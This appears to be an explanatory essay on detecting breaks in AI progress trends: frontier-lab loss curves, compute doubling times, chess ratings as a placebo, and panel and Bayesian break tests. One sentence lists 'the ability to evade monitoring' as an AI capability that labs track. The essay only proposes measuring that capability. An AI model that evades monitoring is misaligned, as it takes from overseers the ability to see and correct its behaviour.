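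METR offered a possible explanation on 5 December, in a research note that it describes as less thoroughly reviewed than its reports. Models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for example to reason at length before answering. Improving this can raise benchmark scores while the base model's loss barely changes. *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly the same loss but scored 127 and 149. Much of the gain came from reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which a model learns by trial and error.

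The two sources of progress could offset each other. Suppose better use of output tokens adds 13 points a year and better pretraining adds 2, and the two figures then swap. The index rises by 15 points a year throughout, even though the loss suddenly falls much faster. This explains the missing break only if gains from output tokens slowed just as gains from pretraining sped up. That could happen if OpenAI moved researchers and computing power from one to the other, but METR presents its explanation only as a hypothesis.

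A simpler possibility is that the indices follow the whole industry, while the loss series follows one company. A later comment on nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, splits Epoch's index by company. The rate of improvement about doubled for OpenAI's models in 2024 and for Anthropic's in late 2025, after which Anthropic's led the index. An improvement at OpenAI could leave the industry's record series unchanged as long as OpenAI's models did not overtake Anthropic's. Running the break test on OpenAI's index scores alone would check this, although it would leave even fewer data points.

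### Which data would help

The two accounts of OpenAI's bend differ on research and computing power, and a chart of loss against date shows neither. Raschka would like to see loss plotted against the computing power used for training. If the recent models lay on the same curve as the old ones, larger training runs would explain the fall in loss. If they lay below it, OpenAI must have improved its data or methods. We would also need to know when each improvement was ready to use to tell whether they had accumulated over two years.

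Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that most of the Claude models released in 2026, including frontier models, each took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train, and in many cases far fewer. Very large training runs are therefore unlikely to explain most of Anthropic's recent progress, though they could still explain OpenAI's.

Kaplan wants to track several measures instead of the loss alone, because the loss doesn't reflect gains from reinforcement learning, and a company can change it by adjusting the training mix or the evaluation format. Oaoage lists overall capability, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research, and reports that Anthropic plans to share data with OpenAI and others. The effect of AI on research speed bears most directly on whether the faster rate will last. If AI's contribution to research was already large in early 2026 and kept growing,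 a lasting acceleration would be more plausible. According to Lorica, Pachocki expects a burst of advances in training methods, made partly with AI, as early as 2027. If that burst came just as a catch-up ended, the loss could keep falling at the new rate for a different reason.

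## What would count as evidence of a 2012 break across many benchmarks

Good evidence for a general break would require many benchmarks with long records on both sides of 2012, with progress on each speeding up when deep learning reached it and not at other times. Few benchmarks are suitable because, as Ho and colleagues note, most reach their ceiling within years or even months of their introduction.

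The claim that deep learning broke the trend in 2012 can mean four things:

1. Scores on one benchmark jumped. This is a level shift, and a break test can detect it if there are enough earlier results to establish a trend.
2. Progress on one benchmark became permanently faster. This is a slope change, so the test also needs several later results.
3. Many fields sped up together. No single benchmark can show this, but a test that pools many of them can.
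4. Deep learning caused the change. No break test can establish this, because the test uses only dates and scores.

### Neural networks reached different fields in different years

A break in 2012 is the wrong prediction for many fields. *Compute Trends Across Three Eras of Machine Learning* (Sevilla, Heim and colleagues, 2022) places the change in speech recognition between 2009 and early 2012, before AlexNet won. By then, four leading speech laboratories agreed that deep learning would bring major advances. In the board game Go, the change came with DeepMind's AlphaGo in late 2015. The table gives dated results for four fields.

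| Field and benchmark | Results before 2012 | Results from 2012 on | When neural networks should have changed the trend |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs, ImageNet winners | 2 | 6 | 2012 |
| Handwritten digits, MNIST records | about 6 | about 3 | around 2010 |
| Chess, yearly top rating | 27 | 12 | around 2020 |
| English–German translation, 2014 test set | 0 | all | 2014–2016 |

MNIST is a set of handwritten digits with 10,000 test images. *The MNIST Database of handwritten digits* (LeCun and Cortes) lists results from 1998 to 2010, during which the lowest error rate fell from 0.7% to 0.35%. In February 2012, seven months before AlexNet's win, *Multi-column Deep Neural Networks for Image Classification* (Cireşan, Meier and Schmidhuber, 2012) reported an error rate of 0.23%, close to the human rate of about 0.2%. A rate of 0.23% is 23 mistakes, and chance alone would make such a count vary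 by about five, so the benchmark had almost no room left to show an acceleration after 2012. The break is also hard to date because neural networks had already set most of the earlier records, including the one in 1998.

*Measuring the Progress of AI Research* (Eckersley and Nasser, 2017) collects scores for many AI tasks, but its English–German translation series use test sets from 2014 and 2015. Scores on older test sets are not comparable with these, because some texts are harder to translate than others. An analyst who joined the scores into one series could mistake a change of test set for a break.

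### Chess has a "2012 break" without deep learning

The Swedish Chess Computer Association rated chess programs by playing them against one another, and Our World in Data's *Chess ability of the best computers* (2023) uses these ratings. The record has 39 year-end top ratings from 1984 to 2023, with 1994 missing. No leader before 2020 used a neural network to evaluate positions, so chess can serve as a placebo. The supposed cause of a 2012 break was absent, so a test for a break in that year should find none.

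Instead, it finds a large break. A single line has a sum of squared residuals of 219,200, and separate lines up to 2011 and from 2012 have a combined sum of 104,100:

F = [(219,200 − 104,100)/2] / [104,100/35] ≈ 19

The p-value is about two in a million. But the change is a slowdown, from 56 rating points a year to 38.

Much of this comes from 2008, when the top rating jumped by 303 points. AI Impacts' *Historic trends in chess AI* counts that jump as four years of progress at the earlier rate. The association also switched to a faster processor that year, so part of the jump came from hardware. Testing for a break in 2008 instead gives an even larger F of about 37.

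From 2008 to 2016, the processor stayed the same, which makes those years a fairer comparison:

| Year | 2008 | 2009 | 2010 | 2011 | 2012 | 2013 | 2014 | 2015 | 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top rating | 3238 | 3232 | 3227 | 3216 | 3221 | 3241 | 3295 | 3334 | 3366 |

A single line now has a sum of 8,038. The line for 2008–2011 has a sum of 9 and the line for 2012–2016 a sum of 220, or 229 together:

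F = [(8,038 − 229)/2] / [229/5] ≈ 85

The p-value is about 0.0001, and this time the break is an acceleration, from a loss of 7 points a year to a gain of 38. **Chess shows a highly significant acceleration in 2012, eight years before a neural network topped the list.**

The p-value is far too small because the nine ratings are not independent. Deep Rybka 3 led from 2008 to 2010 and its successor led in 2011 and 2012, so the first five ratings are repeated measurements of two programs, which makes the scatter look tiny. A series of only record ratings for these years would have one result from 2008 and four from 2013 onwards, and one result before 2012 is too few for any test.

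Chess progress did not accelerate when neural networks came into use. The top rating rose by about 45 points a year from 2012 to 2019 and by only 4 a year from 2020 to 2023. The later rate is based on only four results, and ratings may also have become less informative as the best programs drew more of their games.

### Training compute changed pace around 2010

There is much more data on training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a system. Sevilla and colleagues estimated it for 123 milestone systems published between 1952 and 2022. They fitted growth rates before and after two possible starting dates for deep learning, leaving out a few unusually small systems.

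| Period | Systems | Doubling time in months | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1952–2009 | 19 | 21.3 | 16.2 to 31.3 |
| 2010–2022 | 98 | 5.6 | 5.0 to 6.2 |
| 1952–2011 | 26 | 19.6 | 15.6 to 25.0 |
| 2012–2022 | 91 | 5.7 | 4.9 to 6.7 |

The difference between the growth rates before and after 2010 is about ten times its standard error. This is not a formal break test, but no correction for searching over dates would make that difference insignificant. The date of the break is less clear, because Sevilla and colleagues saw no jump, and moving the start of the later period from 2010 to 2012 barely changed the results.

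They chose 2010 for historical reasons. By then, researchers were already training large models on graphics processors (GPUs), and several deep networks had performed very well. Earlier networks had matched AlexNet on two of the features that made it famous, its depth and its use of GPUs.

Growth estimates also depend on the period. A 2018 OpenAI analysis of 15 systems put the doubling time since 2012 at 3.4 months. Sevilla and colleagues got a similar figure of 3.7 months from their own data for nearly the same years, so OpenAI's small sample was not the main reason its estimate differed from 5.7 months.

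The fast growth has continued. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, estimates that training compute for frontier language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of fourfold to sixfold. At fivefold a year, compute doubles every 5.2 months. This estimate covers a narrower group of systems than the 2022 study, but the pace is about the same.

A break in compute does not show that performance also broke. Suppose that each doubling of compute cuts a benchmark's error rate by a fixed percentage. Doublings became 3.8 times as frequent after 2010, so an error rate that had been falling by 9% a year would start to fall by 29% a year. These figures are close to the ImageNet estimates of 9% and 34%, but the agreement means little because the 9% comes from only two results.

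Progress could also have stayed steady if each improvement needed more compute than the last. Researchers would then have had to increase compute faster to maintain the old pace. Or better results may have come first and attracted larger budgets, in which case progress would have caused the break in compute.

### Getting more power from each benchmark

Fixing the date, direction or kind of change in advance makes a test more powerful. With twelve results, testing the slope alone lowers the minimum detectable slope change from 1.3σ to 1.1σ per interval. Predicting an acceleration and counting only positive changes as evidence lowers it further, to about 0.9σ, but the analyst then cannot claim to have found a slowdown. Under that rule, no one could have cited the full chess series in support of deep learning, though the acceleration from 2008 to 2016 would still have been allowed as evidence.

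Using all submissions instead of only the records adds data and avoids selecting lucky results. The compute study shows the gain. Sevilla and colleagues estimated growth in the early deep learning years in both ways, measured in factors of ten per year:

| Data | Systems | 95% interval for growth |
|---|---|---|
| Record-setting systems, 2009–2016 | 7 | 0.3 to 1.2 |
| All systems, 2010–2016 | 20 | 0.4 to 0.9 |

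The interval for all systems is a little over half as wide as the one for record-setting systems. The old growth rate among record-setting systems was between 0.1 and 0.3, so the change is clear in the full data but barely visible in the records alone.

LeCun and Cortes list more than 60 MNIST results, of which only about five set a yearly record. But 28 of the 60-plus results come from a single 1998 paper, so the analyst should treat results from the same paper as a cluster, for example by averaging them or by resampling whole papers in a bootstrap.

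The mix of submissions can also change. In 2009, one team reported an error rate of 7.7% for a very simple method, when the record was 0.39%. The team was studying the method and not trying to beat the record. A trend through all submissions therefore describes typical published work, which may not follow the frontier. Using each team's best result from each year is a reasonable compromise.

### Pooling many benchmarks

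If several benchmarks broke at the same time, the analyst can combine them even if none shows a clear break alone. Bai (2010), in *Common breaks in means and variances for panel data*, gives a method for finding the shared date. The term "panel data" means several series covering the same period. The method has three steps:

1. Choose a candidate date and fit each series separately before and after it. The size and direction of the change can differ between series.
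2. Add up the squared residuals over all the series.
3. Repeat this for every candidate date and pick the one with the smallest total.

Adding observations to a single series never determines the exact date of a break, because only the few observations near the break help to date it. As the number of series with the same break date grows, the probability of finding the exact date approaches 100%. Bai simulated series of ten observations with a break after the fifth. The noise had a standard deviation of 1, and each series shifted at the break by a random amount between −2 and 2. The estimated date was very unreliable with one series, but correct every time with 100. Even when the break came just before the last observation, more series made the estimate more precise.

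These results apply to changes in an average. Benchmarks have trends, so each one needs at least two results before the break and two after it. Bai's method also assumes that a break exists and estimates its date, so the analyst needs a separate test to establish whether anything changed.

The simplest such test averages the estimated slope changes of m benchmarks, each measured in units of its own σ. If every estimate has standard error s and the errors in any two of them have correlation r, the standard error of the average is

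s · √[(1 + (m − 1)r)/m]

If the benchmarks are independent, r is zero and the formula becomes s/√m. The minimum detectable average break also shrinks by a factor of √m. The table gives this minimum as a share of the minimum for one benchmark.

| Benchmarks | r = 0 | r = 0.2 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 50% | 63% | 79% |
| 9 | 33% | 54% | 75% |
| 16 | 25% | 50% | 73% |
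| 25 | 20% | 48% | 72% |

One noisy benchmark with twelve yearly results, and a σ of two years' progress, gave a test only a 26% chance of detecting a doubling of the rate. Four such benchmarks would raise this to about 80% if they were independent. With a correlation of 0.2, it would take about eleven. **Above a correlation of about 0.28, no number of benchmarks would be enough.**

Correlation is likely because the same people, hardware and methods affect many benchmarks. For example, the paper by Cireşan and colleagues lowered the best error rate by 34% on MNIST, by 39% on a set of small colour photographs called CIFAR-10, and by 35% on scanned Chinese characters. The method was useful for several kinds of image, but if the team had published a year later, all three records would have come a year later. They therefore provide much less evidence about timing than three independent dates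 would.

If only half of the benchmarks sped up, the average break is half as large as if all of them had, and detecting it takes four times as many independent benchmarks. A significant result would not show which benchmarks sped up. *A new test for common breaks* points out this limitation of panel tests.

Bai also notes that when series break at different dates, the common-break method can be seen as estimating the average date. If speech changed in 2010, photographs in 2012, translation in 2015 and chess in 2020, the average would be 2014, when none of them changed. To avoid this, the analyst can measure time in each field from its own expected break date and pool the slope changes at that point. This tests whether fields sped up when deep learning reached them, which is a better question than whether they all sped up in 2012.

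The expected dates have to come from evidence other than the scores, such as when most researchers in a field switched methods. The analyst should write them down, along with the list of benchmarks, before fitting any lines. Otherwise the analyst could easily leave out a benchmark that shows no break, or move a field's date by a year so that a break appears.

### Placebo dates

A placebo test repeats the whole analysis at dates when nothing should have changed. If the breaks at those dates are as large as the break at the real date, the result is not evidence for the proposed cause.

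In *Coupled-NeuralHP*, Rafe and Das (2026) used this approach for events in 2022. They modelled how AI patents relate to Google searches about AI, and measured how much the model improved when they split the data at each month of that year. Four months contained milestones, such as the launch of ChatGPT, and the other eight served as placebos. The best split was in February, a placebo month, and the month of ChatGPT's launch ranked 11th of 12. Without the placebos, the improvement at a milestone might have been mistaken for a real break.

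Placebo dates work less well as a significance test on a short series. With 12 candidate dates, the real one would rank first by chance one time in 12, so the p-value can never be below 0.08. Reaching 0.05 takes at least 20 candidates, but a record of fifteen results has only ten possible dates with three results on each side. Neighbouring dates also give similar statistics, and a true slope change makes the dates around it look like breaks too.

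Placebo fields avoid some of these problems. For 2012, these would be fields that deep learning had not yet reached, such as chess, Go and translation. An analyst could compare their average slope change with that of image and speech benchmarks. A speed-up in both groups would point to a shared cause such as faster computers, while a speed-up only in images and speech would be much better evidence for deep learning. One placebo field is not enough, because replacing a single dominant program can create a sharp break, as the chess ratings show.

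### A Bayesian comparison

A Bayes factor calculated from BIC scores overstates the evidence for a break on a short series. A better one requires the analyst to state in advance how large they expect a break to be, and that choice affects the result.

The ImageNet speed-up is a simple example. Its estimate on the log scale is 0.33 a year, with a standard error of about 0.22. Suppose that the speed-up from a break, if there was one, follows a half-normal distribution. Smaller speed-ups are then more likely, and we can set the distribution's scale so that there is about a two-thirds chance that the speed-up was below 0.40 a year, the average rate of progress over the eight years. Under these assumptions, the data are about 2.1 times as likely with a break as without one. This Bayes factor would raise the probability of a break from 20% to 35%, or from 50% to 68%.

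If the analyst expects speed-ups ten times as large, the Bayes factor falls to about 0.3, so the same data become evidence against a break. A vague prior that allows for enormous changes therefore biases the test against finding a break. No prior can raise the factor above about 3.2, the value obtained by predicting a speed-up of exactly 0.33.

Bayes factors from independent benchmarks multiply, as long as the size of the break in one gives no information about its size in the others. Four benchmarks with a factor of 2.1 each would have a combined factor of about 20, enough to raise a prior probability of 20% to 84%. Multiplying the factors of correlated benchmarks would exaggerate the evidence.

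The comparison should also include a break at some other date. Suppose an analyst gives a 50% probability to no break, 25% to a break at the field's expected date, and 25% to a break at one of ten other dates, or 2.5% each. Suppose the data then rule out a steady trend and fit only the expected date and four neighbouring dates, all equally well, as can easily happen with a slope change. The probability of the expected date is then 25/35, or 71%, which leaves a 29% chance that the break happened at one of the other four.

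### Was deep learning the cause?

A pooled speed-up at the expected dates could still have several causes. Deep networks spread at about the same time as GPUs and large labelled datasets, and GPUs could have helped older methods too. Sevilla and colleagues note that researchers were training support-vector machines, a popular alternative to neural networks, on GPUs by 2008. More people can also start working on a benchmark after a famous result, as happened with ImageNet.

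The different adoption dates help separate these causes. Faster chips become available to every field at about the same time, so they cannot easily explain why one field sped up in 2010 and another in 2015. But the adoption dates depend on the scores, because researchers adopted deep learning when it started to beat their existing methods. A field that happened to have a good year with neural networks would switch that year, and the trend would seem to break at the switch even if progress later returned to its old pace.

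We do not know how fast the older methods would have improved. On ImageNet, the 2012 runner-up gives one comparison, but almost every team had switched to neural networks by 2014, so there is no later trend for the older methods. Researchers could partly reconstruct that trend by giving the older methods the same data, computing power and years of refinement that neural networks received. This experiment would compare the methods directly, without a break test.
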